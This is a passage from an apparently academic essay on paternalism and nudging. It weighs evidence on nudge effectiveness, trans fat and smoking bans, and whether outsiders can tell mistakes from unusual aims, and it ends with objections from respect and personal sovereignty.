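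Bubb and Pildes (2014), in *How Behavioral Economics Trims Its Sails and Why*, argue that a commitment to freedom of choice has made policy analysis incomplete, because it leaves out mandates that might work better. They also argue that a default formally preserves choice but works as a mandate for many people. Officials who believe that anyone can opt out have less reason to worry about where they set the default, which Bubb and Pildes say has led them to set defaults at the wrong levels. Their examples come from retirement saving, consumer credit and environmental protection.

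Suppose an employer enrols all its staff in a pension by default, at 3% of pay. A worker who would have joined anyway and saved 8% may stay at 3% out of inertia. The inertia that makes the default effective also keeps people from leaving when it is bad for them. An official who thinks the default is harmless because anyone who dislikes it can leave will therefore set L in the formula too close to zero.

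This is a strong objection to careless defaults, but it doesn't show that mandates are better. An official who picks the wrong default would probably pick the wrong mandatory rate too, and even workers who noticed the mistake could not change their rate. Mandates are better when officials know the right rate and it is much the same for everyone. Bubb and Pildes make a stronger point when they say that analysts should compare defaults with mandates, as the formula requires.

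Sunstein now partly agrees. He writes that nudgers might support mandates and bans if the evidence is very strong, and he mentions trans fats and saving for retirement. In an earlier article, *Nudges that fail*, he wrote that when a nudge doesn't work, officials can do nothing, try a better nudge, or add incentives, mandates or bans. The remaining disagreement is that Sunstein is more willing than Bubb and Pildes to see a failed nudge as a sign that people know what they want.

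### Whether nudges crowd out stronger rules

George Loewenstein, one of Camerer's co-authors in 2003, has since turned against much of this work. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) say they were mistaken to think that many social problems could be solved cheaply by helping individuals choose better. They call this focus on individuals the i-frame, and contrast it with the s-frame, which focuses on the system of rules and institutions people live under. They point out that new technologies and institutions, not survival tips, made people safer from cold and hunger. They think the same is true of weaknesses of judgement. State and workplace pensions, for instance, protect people from present bias as housing protects them from cold.

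Part of Chater and Loewenstein's complaint is that nudges achieve little. Even a successful nudge may not solve the problem it was meant for. In one large Swiss trial, a supplier enrolled individual customers in a more expensive green electricity tariff by default, and more than 85% of them stayed on it for years. Chater and Loewenstein argue that this mostly reallocated existing green power and did not directly change how the country generated electricity.

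They also think that nudges weaken support for rules that would work. In experiments by Loewenstein, David Hagmann and Emily Ho, telling people about a green energy nudge lowered their support for a carbon tax. When the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax went up. Seth Werfel asked randomly chosen Japanese households to report what they had done to save energy, and those households were then less supportive of a carbon tax than others. Alexander Maki and colleagues reviewed many studies of environmental behaviour and found only a small negative effect on support for policy.

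Chater and Loewenstein add that companies have an interest in presenting social problems as matters of personal responsibility. They describe decades of campaigns in which corporations did this while lobbying against regulation and taxes. They think behavioural scientists have unintentionally helped these companies. They make this case in a later book, *It's on You*, which Loewenstein discusses in Bittel's interview, *Why Climate Change and the Obesity Epidemic Are Not Your Fault*.

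Sunstein disagrees in his reply to them, *Conspiracy theory* (2023). He says he has worked on well over 2,000 regulations and scores of legislative proposals, and knows of no case in which a nudge stopped or deterred a stronger rule. He thinks a nudge is more likely to help bring about a rule, by alerting officials to a problem. He also dismisses the surveys, because a drop in support among people who have just heard about a nudge doesn't show how legislatures behave.

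He is right that the surveys are weak evidence about legislation, but his own experience isn't conclusive either. A regulator sees only the proposals that reach his desk, and if nudges do crowd out stronger rules, many of those rules would never get that far. The experiments show an effect on what people say they support, but no one in this exchange has shown that it changes what governments do.

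Sunstein's better argument is that behavioural science has led to mandates, such as American rules on fuel economy and energy efficiency. These rules reduce pollution, but he says that the overwhelming majority of their benefits are savings for the people who buy the cars and appliances. Buyers could have had those savings anyway by choosing efficient models, so officials could count them as benefits only by arguing that buyers make mistakes. Without those savings, Sunstein says, the rules would fail a cost-benefit test. This also answers Bubb and Pildes to some extent, since officials here did use behavioural findings to justify a mandate.

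Thaler (2023), in *Nudging is being framed*, rejects the division into two frames as unhelpful. He objects that Chater and Loewenstein ignore politics, since systemic rules need laws and regulations. He also says that research on retirement saving has always been about the system. Chater and Loewenstein reply to their critics that they worry the public, and even some academics, now treat nudging as the whole of behavioural public policy.

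The two sides have also argued about each other's rhetoric, though this dispute has no bearing on whether nudges work. In *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), Sunstein argues that critics of nudging now use the stock objections to reform that the economist Albert Hirschman listed: that a reform will backfire, achieve nothing or endanger something valuable. In *The rhetoric of reaction extended* (2023), Chater and Loewenstein answer that Hirschman was writing about powerful interests that resisted the welfare state, which was a far larger change than any nudge.

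Much of what Chater and Loewenstein want isn't paternalistic, although Sunstein tentatively counts them as defenders of coercive paternalism. A carbon tax, for example, protects other people from the buyer's emissions, so Mill could have supported one. Their argument bears on paternalism only where the harm falls mainly on the person choosing, as with saving for retirement and, in large part, diet.

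### How much nudges change behaviour

As Chater and Loewenstein report, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared all 126 randomized trials run by two large American nudge units, covering 23 million people, with nudge trials published in academic journals. In the journal trials, nudges increased take-up of the encouraged behavior by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

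DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish trials with striking results, whereas the nudge units' records also include the disappointing ones. They also asked people to predict the results. Academics expected much larger effects than practitioners did, presumably because practitioners had seen more nudges fail.

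Researchers also disagree about how to correct for the missing results. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 published studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as small to medium. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and estimated how many null results had gone unpublished. The average fell to 0.04, and they could not rule out that it was zero.

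The size of such a correction depends on assumptions about which studies are missing. An average near zero could also mean that some nudges work well and many others don't work at all. The nudge units' records need no correction because they include every trial, so their figure of 1.4 points is the more reliable guide to what a typical government nudge achieves. That figure may understate the effect of defaults if the Swiss electricity trial is typical of them.

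A nudge that changes the behaviour of 14 people in every thousand can still pass the asymmetric test, since it costs little to run and hardly hurts anyone. But if 700 of those thousand were making a mistake, at least 686 still would be. Conly's claim that gentle methods don't fix the problem is therefore well supported for ordinary nudges. Whether a ban would do better depends on how much it would burden the 300 who were not making a mistake.

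### What happened after bans

Trans fats are the usual example of a ban that works. New York City first asked restaurants to limit them voluntarily, but few complied, and the city made the limit compulsory a year later. *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality*, a modelling study of possible rules for England, cites an analysis of the city's major fast-food chains before and after the change. Trans fat per serving fell by 83%, or more than 2 grams, while saturated fat rose by only 0.5 grams. The restaurants mostly had not replaced trans fat with saturated fat, which is also harmful, so the rule achieved its purpose, as Conly's conditions require.

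The effect on health is harder to measure. *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* includes a study by Eric Brandt and colleagues (2017) that used hospital records from 2002 to 2013 to compare 11 New York State counties that restricted trans fats in restaurants with 25 that did not. The study compared how admissions changed in each group, so that a statewide decline would not be credited to the restrictions. Three or more years after the restrictions began, admissions for heart attack and stroke had fallen by 6.2% more in the counties that had them. Most of this difference came from heart attacks, and the fall in strokes alone was small enough to be due to chance.

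Only highly urban counties had the restrictions. Brandt and his colleagues compared them with similar counties and adjusted for existing trends and for people who commuted between the two groups. But they could not randomly assign the rule, and New York City was adopting other health measures during the same period, such as calorie counts on chain restaurant menus. Those measures may have caused some of the 6.2%.

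The harm from trans fats falls mainly on the person who eats them, although insurers and taxpayers share the medical bills. The ban is therefore paternalistic to the extent that it aims to protect diners. But since hardly anyone has a taste for trans fats, as Conly noted, the ban overrides almost no one's considered choice. In the formula, p is high and L is close to zero. The ban's success is good evidence for removing options that nobody particularly wants, but not much evidence for removing cigarettes, which smokers do want.

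Laws against smoking indoors took away something people wanted, and in some places heart attacks fell afterwards. Loomis and Juster (2012), in *Association of Indoor Smoke-Free Air Laws with Hospital Admissions*, used county records from before and after statewide laws in Florida and New York, and adjusted for existing trends, the seasons and earlier local laws. More than three years after the laws passed, hospital admissions for heart attack were 18.4% lower in Florida and 15.5% lower in New York than expected without the laws. The plausible range was wide, especially for Florida, where it was 8.8% to 28%.

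Finland extended its smoking ban to restaurants in June 2007. *Extension of Public Smoking Ban Was Not Associated with Any Immediate Effect* examined all acute stroke admissions on the mainland from May 2005 to June 2009 and found no change in the rate in the first week, the first month or the whole period. This is a reason not to assume that every such law produces a large and rapid benefit. It doesn't contradict the American heart attack results, since the study counted strokes and the Finnish law extended an existing ban.

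Even the favourable results are poor evidence for paternalism, because indoor smoking bans are mainly meant to protect staff and other customers from smoke, which Mill's harm principle allows. Smokers may also benefit if they smoke less when they have to go outside, but hospital totals don't separate smokers from the people around them, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from protecting people against their own choices.

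Helmet laws are a better test, since the rider bears most of the harm and often wants to ride without a helmet. The evidence that helmets save lives is strong, but deaths avoided measure only the gain. The formula must also include the loss to riders who knew the risk and preferred to take it.

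## Whether a mistake can be told apart from an unusual aim

Applying the asymmetric test requires an estimate of how many people choose by mistake, which in turn requires some way to recognise a mistake. To an observer, a rider who has misjudged the danger of going without a helmet looks the same as one who knows the danger but loves the wind. Means paternalists have to tell the two apart, because they aim to correct only choices that fail by the chooser's own standards.

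Some cases are harder to judge than helmet use. Suppose Ruth, a 55-year-old office worker, wants to cash in her $200,000 pension fund and open a restaurant. Suppose also that 60% of restaurants like hers fail within five years and lose the owner's money, while she puts her own risk at 20%. She is far too optimistic, but opening the restaurant isn't necessarily a mistake.

Let G be how much better off she would be, by her own standards, if the restaurant succeeded than if she kept the pension, and let B be how much worse off she would be if it failed. Opening the restaurant makes sense if the chance of success times G is greater than the chance of failure times B. At the odds she believes in, G only has to be more than a quarter of B. At the true odds, it has to be more than one and a half times B. Her optimism therefore leads her to the wrong choice only if G is between a quarter of B and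 one and a half times B. If G is larger, she would open the restaurant even if she knew the true odds. Anyone who wants to stop her for her own good needs to know G and B, and studies of restaurants don't measure either.

### Whose ranking the law enforces

Conly says that her paternalism is not perfectionism, because the law should serve aims people already have. Jonathan Pugh, an Oxford philosopher who published a reply to her in 2014, thinks it can still become perfectionist. Most people want both health and pleasure, so a law that restricts pleasure for the sake of health doesn't impose a foreign value on them, but it may still impose a different weighting of the values they have. Ruth and a legislator may both want a secure old age and both see the appeal of running a business. If the legislator stops her because he thinks security should come first, he has replaced her ranking with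 his own.

Conly's best reply is that she can point to an error, such as Ruth's belief about her odds, without disputing anyone's ranking, and then ask whether the person would make the same choice if the error were corrected. Pugh concedes that coercion might be warranted to prevent acts that threaten health and that people perform only because of a cognitive error, but he worries about how theorists identify such acts. If they define caring properly about one's health as caring enough not to smoke, every smoker is in error by definition and nobody can knowingly choose the risk. Someone who argued that Ruth must be short-sighted because only short-sighted people spend their pensions would be reasoning the same way.

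Gründel (2014), reviewing Conly's book in German, criticises her for writing that many people give the future disproportionately little weight without saying what weight would be proportionate or clearly defining rationality. Gründel contrasts her with the economist Gary Becker, who modelled addicts as rational people who value the present more than others do, whereas Conly considers the same addicts irrational. Similarly, the philosopher Danny Scoccia thinks it is hard to say whether smoking or overeating is irrational at all, and he objects that nudgers don't follow people's real preferences.

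Present bias gives Conly a partial answer. A smoker who steadily cares little about the future will plan to smoke next year and be content with that plan, while a smoker with present bias will plan to stop and then not do it. Both may smoke the same number of cigarettes, but only the second acts against their own plan. This answer would not help Conly with Ruth, who has no plan to give up her restaurant.

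Gerald Dworkin supports the point about unusual aims with a list of people who don't put health first. They include Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions, women who risk death for the chance of a healthy baby, cancer patients who turn down chemotherapy to stay fertile, athletes who take dangerous drugs to perform better, and the American judge Robert Jackson, who kept working despite warnings that it would shorten his life. Dworkin doesn't claim that these cases are typical, or even that interference would always be wrong in them. But he notes that competent patients have an absolute right to refuse treatment, and he doubts that anyone who judges policies only by their consequences can justify that right.

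Conly's own conditions deal with most of the list. A coercive law must prevent something that defeats people's actual ends, but a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood is achieving the end she cares about most. Conly could also defend the right to refuse treatment on the grounds that people who feared forced treatment might avoid doctors. That argument would justify it only as a useful rule, not as the absolute right Dworkin describes.

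A law can make an exception for an unusual aim that is well known, as Britain does by letting Sikhs who wear turbans ride motorcycles without a helmet. This exception works because an official can fairly easily check whether a man is wearing a turban. It would be much harder to check whether Ruth has wanted to run a restaurant since she was nine. Exemptions will therefore protect people whose unusual aims belong to a recognised group, but do little for someone like Ruth.

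### Whether there is a true preference to find

To work out what people really want, behavioural economists usually imagine them without their biases. Sunstein and Thaler ask what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, whose consistent preferences would appear if someone removed the shell. They argue that nobody has shown such an agent exists. Psychologists can explain the shell, but nobody has explained how the agent inside reasons without error.

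Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked one group of students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave a second group the mug first and asked at what price they would sell it. Both groups were choosing whether to leave with a mug or with cash, yet the first group's median value for the mug was $3.12 and the second's was $7.12. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

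Infante and his co-authors imagine SuperReasoner, who is like an ordinary man called Joe except that he has no limits of attention, knowledge, reasoning or self-control. Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner knows everything the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. That may still not settle which is better for him, because there may be no formula that trades enjoyment against health. If there isn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is in front. Joe's choice would then still depend on the display even if all his errors were removed.

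Ruth could be in the same position. She might refuse to swap her pension for a restaurant, and if she had inherited the restaurant, she might refuse to swap it for the pension. In that case it would be wrong to say that deep down she prefers the pension.

One answer is that we can identify some mistakes without assuming a hidden preference, as Infante and colleagues accept. A household that buys electricity from an expensive supplier because the tariffs are confusing has made a mistake, since everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Ruth could make this kind of mistake in estimating her odds, but not in deciding to open the restaurant, because there is no agreed ranking of restaurants and pensions to compare her decision with.

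Another answer, in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, is that the critics rely on the wrong idea of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, while structural rationality concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. On the structural account, correcting a preference means asking what would fit with the person's other beliefs and values, which requires no perfect reasoner inside them. Nor does everyone who favours correcting preferences assume that a perfect reasoner is trapped inside each person. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *On the Econ within*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack, though he is one of their main targets.

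The structural answer supports the idea that people make mistakes, but it is less useful for identifying them. If Ruth says that she would never gamble with her old age and also believes that a restaurant is a gamble, she has to change something. But she could restore consistency either by keeping the pension or by admitting that she is willing to gamble after all.

If people lack settled preferences, liberals who defend them against paternalism also face a problem, because they can't simply tell officials to respect preferences that don't exist. Thoma (2020), discussing Robert Sugden's work, asks how welfare economics can remain anti-paternalist when people's choices don't form a consistent ranking. Sugden proposes valuing people's opportunities to choose, whatever explains those choices. People who know that their choices vary with the setting may still want officials to respect those choices.

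For someone like Joe, moving the fruit to the front doesn't override a settled preference, which makes nudges easier to defend. A ban on cake needs more justification, because it denies cake to people who want it at that moment.

### What an outsider would have to know

Even if Ruth does have a settled preference, an outsider would still have to discover it and then measure how far her choice departs from it. Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, compare this task to central planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that planners could not run an economy because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people. Rizzo and Whitman think that knowledge of people's temptations, and of how they deal with them, is scattered in the same way.

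A study by Joel Waldfogel found that people got between 10% and 18% more value per dollar from things they had bought themselves than from gifts. The givers were mostly friends and relatives, who presumably knew the recipients better than any official could. But most of the purchases were things like sweaters and books, which people buy often and can judge quickly. People get much less practice at saving for old age, so the study is weak evidence about the choices that worry Conly.

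The difficulty of measuring bias is more serious. Rizzo and Whitman take an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin's work on sin taxes, in which half the population has no self-control problem. If the other half has a β of 0.99, which is almost no bias, the best tax is 5.15%. If the other half has a β of 0.90, the best tax is 63.71%. A government that assumed a β of 0.90 when it was really 0.99 would set the tax about twelve times too high. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary enormously between studies, and sometimes within one. Even a perfect measurement of bias would not be enough to determine the best rate, because the rate also depends on assumptions about the good. The earlier example also assumed a β of 0.90 in half the population, but its different assumptions about the good gave a rate of 14.9%.

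Biases can also counteract each other. Someone too impatient to worry about lung cancer may also overestimate the risk of getting it, and so smoke less than they would with neither bias. An official who noticed only the impatience would push them further from what they want. Ruth's optimism draws her towards the restaurant, but status quo bias may keep her in her job, and a dread of losses may make the pension hard to give up. If those two biases are strong, she might have opened the restaurant ten years earlier had she had no biases at all.

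People often correct themselves. Rizzo and Whitman describe a worker who tends to spend his wages on drink on payday, so he takes a route home that avoids the bar or has his pay sent straight to the bank. Ruth may have agreed with her sister to close the restaurant if it loses money for six months. An official who saw only her withdrawal form would see the risk but wouldn't know about the agreement.

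Rizzo and Whitman add that outside control may weaken self-control, relying partly on experiments in which willpower seemed to run down with use and to grow with practice, like the faculties Mill compared to muscles. The evidence that willpower runs down has held up badly. In 2016, a group of 23 laboratories ran the same test on more than 2,000 people and found an average effect close to zero. This part of their argument is now doubtful, but the rest doesn't depend on it.

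A paternalist can answer that the asymmetric test requires officials to know only whether the total is above zero, not to have a complete account of each person's mind. With trans fats this was fairly easy, because almost nobody lost anything they wanted. Sunstein has argued that behavioural policy can, or plausibly could, overcome the problem of missing knowledge. Rizzo and Whitman dispute this in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*. Their original article argues that paternalists have no right to assume their policies make people better off, without proving that paternalism makes people worse off.

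This seems right for pensions. An official may know much better than Ruth how often restaurants fail but is badly placed to know G and B, which is a reason to tell her the failure rate and let her decide. Conly would object that people hear such figures and don't apply them to themselves. An AI assistant that had managed Ruth's affairs for years might know more about G and B than an official would.

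### Which biases are real

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, doubts that many of the supposed biases are real. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), he divides the argument from bias to paternalism, which he attributes to Conly among others, into three claims: people err systematically, education can hardly correct these errors, and the errors do them serious harm. He thinks all three rest on questionable evidence. He argues that researchers tend to see systematic bias where there is only random error or no error at all, a tendency he calls the bias bias.

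Gigerenzer instead judges a mental shortcut by how well it works in the environment where people use it, a standard he calls ecological rationality. In his later essay *The rationality wars*, he writes that many so-called biases are functional in the real world. If Ruth has cooked for a local club for twenty years and knows which streets are busy on a Tuesday night, she may be right to give her own knowledge more weight than an average that includes people who had never run a kitchen. Gigerenzer also separates risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. A restaurant is a case of uncertainty, and the 60% figure makes Ruth's situation look more like roulette than it is.

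Gigerenzer has good evidence that teaching can work. He and his colleagues gave 160 gynaecologists the figures needed to work out how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram. Only 21% got the answer right when the figures were given as probabilities. After the doctors learned to convert the probabilities into counts of people, such as nine out of every hundred, 87% got it right. College students who took a two-hour course went from 10% correct to 90%, and still scored 90% three months later.

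On costs, he cites a review by Hal Arkes and colleagues. They looked at more than 1,000 studies of preference reversals, in which people rank two options differently depending on how researchers ask. The reversals and their costs largely disappeared once people got financial feedback or others could trade against them. In more than 100 studies of circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the reviewers found no one who was repeatedly exploited as a result.

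Conly can accept most of this. Someone who has learned to interpret a mammogram may still smoke. Arkes and his colleagues mainly examined breaches of logic in laboratories, whereas the harm from smoking appears in death records. Gigerenzer himself says that a lack of evidence that biases are harmful is not evidence that they are harmless. A mental shortcut that works well in most places can also fail in a setting that a company has designed to exploit it, such as a casino. Gigerenzer's criticism is most useful as a demand that paternalists show the harm each bias does before they regulate against it.

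Scientists who have repeated the studies have also had mixed results, but some of the core findings have held up. A team led by Kai Ruggeri gave questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 work on risky choices to about 4,000 people in 19 countries, and reported in 2020 that the main patterns reappeared, though they were often weaker. In 2014 a large collaboration tested 36 groups of people, most of them American, and confirmed that people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved rather than lives lost.

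Ruggeri's group then studied how people in 61 countries choose between money now and more money later, and in 2022 reported the same broad patterns worldwide. Choices were more extreme or inconsistent in countries with high inflation and inequality. This partly supports Gigerenzer, since taking money at once is sensible if it will soon buy less.

Priming findings held up much worse when repeated. When Conly wrote, many popular accounts of human irrationality included experiments in which a slight cue seemed to change people's behaviour without their noticing. In the most famous, students who had read words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "gray", walked more slowly down a corridor. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012 with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch and found no slowing, except when the experimenters expected it. The 2014 collaboration also found no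 effect from showing people an American flag or a picture of money. Kahneman had told readers of his 2011 book that they had no choice but to accept such findings, but he admitted in 2017 that he had relied too much on small studies.

These failures barely weaken Conly's case, which rests mainly on people's optimism, their discounting of distant harm and their failure to apply general risks to themselves. But even a finding that holds in every country describes people on average. If people worldwide tend to be impatient, that doesn't prove that Ruth is, or settle whether her patient or her impatient choices are the mistaken ones.

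### What would count as evidence of a mistake

Economists most often use a person's earlier plan as evidence of what that person wants, and their models of present bias treat the plan as the true preference. Rizzo and Whitman reply that someone who plans to be patient and then gives in could become consistent either by staying patient or by being impatient from the start, and nothing in the plan or the act shows which correction is right. They also doubt that the planner always thinks more clearly. A dieter who swore off dessert and then orders tiramisu may be weak, or may only now have seen how good the tiramisu looks. The economist Ariel Rubinstein suggests that people may be patient about the distant future only because they fail to picture the delay, since waiting 101 days seems much like waiting 111, but waiting one day does not seem much like waiting eleven.

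Earlier plans are better evidence when the person keeps returning to them. A drinker who resolves every morning to stop and gives in every evening has shown something about what he wants, although he could still be wrong about it. Ruth joined her pension scheme at 30 and has hardly thought about it since. If she has planned the restaurant for a decade and loses her nerve only when she has to sign the withdrawal form, her earlier plan counts in favour of the restaurant.

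Later regret is more direct evidence, but it depends heavily on luck. If 60 out of 100 people like Ruth lose their pensions, most of the 60 will probably wish they had kept them, and most of the 40 who succeed will be glad. All 100 took the same gamble, so the regret of the 60 doesn't show that they chose badly. People who played it safe can have regrets too. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found that as time passes, guilt over indulgence fades and regret over missed pleasures grows. Ruth might therefore regret opening the restaurant when asked at 56, but if she had never opened it, she might regret that at 80.

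Regret is better evidence of a mistake when the outcome was predictable. Smokers are the best example. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues reported in 2004 that, in surveys of more than 8,000 smokers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, about 90% said they would not start if they had their lives over again. This is evidence for the regret that Conly had only assumed. It isn't conclusive, because people can say they want something without being willing to give anything up for it, as Rizzo and Whitman point out about people who say they want to save more. Smokers who regret starting also may not support a ban that would make them stop.

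Reflection looks like the fairest test, because the person who made the choice judges it. The statistician Leonard Savage tried it on himself with a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. He first chose a certain $500,000 over a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He then chose a 10% chance of $2.5 million over an 11% chance of $500,000. Many people make the same two choices, but together the choices break the rules of Savage's own theory of rational decisions.

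Savage then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, so only the other 11 mattered. On those 11, both choices were between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain money, so he changed his second answer and concluded that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues accept that Savage could reasonably settle the matter this way, but see no reason to think his way was the only correct one. Someone else might do the same exercise, find the ten chances in eleven more attractive and change the first answer instead. A third person might reject Savage's rules. The result of reflection also depends on who guides it. Ruth may reach one conclusion if a pension adviser takes her through the failure rates and another if a friend takes her through the menu.

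Refusing to change one's mind is even harder to interpret. Suppose Ruth hears the failure rate, thinks it over for three months and still wants the restaurant. This seems to be good evidence of an unusual aim, but she could still be biased. Conly's couple at the altar also knew the divorce rate and didn't think it applied to them. Pugh describes the resulting trap, in which changing her mind shows that Ruth has seen reason and persisting shows how deep her bias goes, so nothing she does could be evidence that her original choice wasn't a mistake.

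One way to tell a mistake from an unusual aim is to ask about the odds and the aim separately. If Ruth believes her restaurant has an 80% chance of success when the real chance is 40%, someone could ask her for the lowest chance at which she would still open it. If she says 50%, opening it is a mistake by her own standard, and nobody else has to decide how much the restaurant should matter to her. If she says 30%, the restaurant is worth the risk to her despite her false belief about the odds. She may lower her answer once she guesses the purpose of the question, and she may have good reasons to think her own chance is better than 40%. But she is well placed to say what risk she would accept, and others can estimate the failure rate from data on restaurants.

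Under a law that binds everyone, officials can't ask each person this question, but a waiting period comes close. If people had to wait three months to cash in their pensions and were sent the failure rate in the meantime, some would withdraw their requests and others would go ahead. This would still not identify every mistake, as Savage's example and the couple at the altar suggest. A ban would stop both groups, and officials would never learn the size of either.

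## Objections from respect, fairness and equality

Some philosophers accept that people reason badly but think that coercing a competent adult for her own good wrongs her, even when it makes her better off. They would object even if officials could tell exactly who was choosing by mistake and could stop only those people. In that case, a comparison of benefits and drawbacks would favour coercion about as strongly as it ever could.

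### Whose decision it is

In a 2000 article, the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that a paternalist substitutes his own judgement for another person's on a matter that is rightly the other person's to decide. The argument has three premises when applied to Ruth and her pension.

1. It is for Ruth to decide whether to cash in her pension.
2. An official who stops her replaces her judgement with his own because he thinks his is better.
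3. It is disrespectful to do this to a competent adult, even if one's own judgement really is better.

Therefore the official wrongs Ruth, even if her restaurant would have failed.

Conly accepts that paternalism replaces people's judgement in a way that other laws don't. When a town wants someone's house for a school access road, a court can accept the owner's view of what the house is worth to her and the town's view of what the road is worth to it, and then compare the two. A paternalist doubts that people know even their own interests.

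But Conly asks why such decisions should belong to the individual alone. Governments wouldn't let a man raise money by charging strangers to beat him severely, even if he consented. They also tax his neighbours for services that benefit him and not them. If the state may burden other people for his sake, she argues, it should be easier to justify burdening him, since he is the one who benefits.

Conly supports this with a case from the philosopher Judith Thomson. A tree has crushed a man, who is unconscious and will die unless surgeons amputate a leg. They may amputate his own leg to save him, but they may not take a leg from someone else. She admits that if the man is awake and refuses, most people, including Thomson, think the surgeons must respect his decision. This makes the case a poor model for a smoking ban, because smokers are awake and many of them would refuse.

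Conly is right, though, that Shiffrin's argument depends on showing which matters are a person's own to decide. Shiffrin's account also makes some of the laws Conly wants easier to defend. Her article was about courts that refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. A court can refuse on the ground that it won't help one party exploit the other, and it need not doubt the judgement of the person who signed. A legislature could defend a cap on interest rates in the same way, but it would be giving up Conly's reason for the cap, which is that borrowers think wishfully.

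### Treating adults as incapable

The political philosopher Jonathan Quong thinks paternalism is wrong because of what it implies about the person subjected to it. He begins with John Rawls's idea that citizens are equals because they share certain abilities.

1. One of these is the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue an idea of a good life.
2. A paternalist interferes because he thinks that someone can't do this well enough in a particular situation.
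3. To act on that belief is to treat the person as if she lacked an ability that makes her an equal.

Quong concludes that there is always a strong moral reason not to treat a sane adult paternalistically, though other reasons may outweigh it.

Conly replies that it is insulting to underestimate people's abilities but not to estimate them accurately. For example, it would be insulting to assume that women can't balance their accounts, because they can, but not to assume that the average person can't do quantum mechanics. She compares people who insist on their own rationality to the emperor in the story, who would have kept his money and his dignity if he had admitted that he couldn't see his new clothes.

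This is a good answer to Quong's third premise. Ruth may be bad at estimating odds and still be able to form and pursue a plan, so an official who notices her weakness hasn't denied that she is his equal. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) similarly argues that the state doesn't deny or diminish someone's moral status by acting on a justified negative judgement about their capacities. It adds that a general law carries less risk of stigma than interference by another individual, because the law discriminates less between people. But the article accepts that policymakers may feel superior to the people they aim to help, or hold them in contempt.

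An accurate view of someone's abilities does not answer every complaint about respect. Conly quotes the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who thinks the main fault of paternalists is that they don't recognise our authority to make our own choices, rather than that they are likely to be wrong about what benefits us. Suppose an adviser correctly tells Ruth that she overrates her chances. She has no complaint against him, but she would have one if he held the same belief and hid her withdrawal form. Since his belief is the same in both cases, her complaint must be about what he did, and Conly's reply defends only the belief. Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, points out that being treated like a child often offends even children, including his own four-year-old. A four-year-old needs looking after, so the offence can't depend on a false estimate of what she can do.

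Conly also argues that letting people ruin themselves does not show respect for them. She suspects that many who defend free choice really believe people who fail deserve to suffer. She expects that accepting paternalism would make people more compassionate, much as teachers stopped calling some pupils lazy once they understood learning disabilities.

*Against Paternalism*, an essay on a libertarian website, replies that Conly confuses respect with concern for someone's welfare. A friend who throws away your cigarettes while you protest may care about you, but he isn't respecting you. Conly could fairly answer that concern matters too, but people can show it without force, for example by lending money to someone in debt, so coercion isn't the only alternative to abandoning people.

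### A right over one's own good

If people have authority over their own lives, the scope of that authority has to be defined. Joel Feinberg called this authority personal sovereignty. In a passage quoted in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he says that when someone rashly endangers his life, it "is after all his life" and belongs to no one else.

Jonathan Parry, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, has proposed a more exact version. In his Cambridge talk *Why Paternalism is Wrong (When it is Wrong)*, Parry (2024) compared a person's good to their body.

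1. People have a right to control how others may use their bodies and property.
2. Competent people have a similar right to control how others may use their good. Once they reject a benefit, nobody may justify interfering with them by pointing to it.
3. A paternalistic law relies on benefits to people who have rejected them.

Therefore the law wrongs those people.

According to *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), LSE's summary of the theory Parry published that year, the wrong of paternalism is trying to benefit people "without adequately consulting our will". This seems to cover people who were never asked as well as those who refused.

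The right would change which benefits legislators may count. Suppose a helmet law reduces a rider's enjoyment by 10 units, but benefits him by 50 through added safety and everyone else by 4 through lower hospital bills. Conly would count both benefits, and the law would pass easily. On Parry's view, if the rider rejects the extra safety, legislators may count only the 4, which is less than the 10 he loses, so the law fails. If the benefit to others were 12, they could pass it over his objections, but to protect others rather than him.

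Conly could answer that a biased refusal shouldn't count, just as the refusal of the friend with the antifreeze doesn't. But bias doesn't usually cancel people's rights. Suppose a woman turns down a generous offer for her house only because owning it makes her overvalue it, as people seem to overvalue mugs they own. The buyer still can't take the house and leave the money. Parry can say the same about a competent smoker who rejects a longer life for bad reasons.

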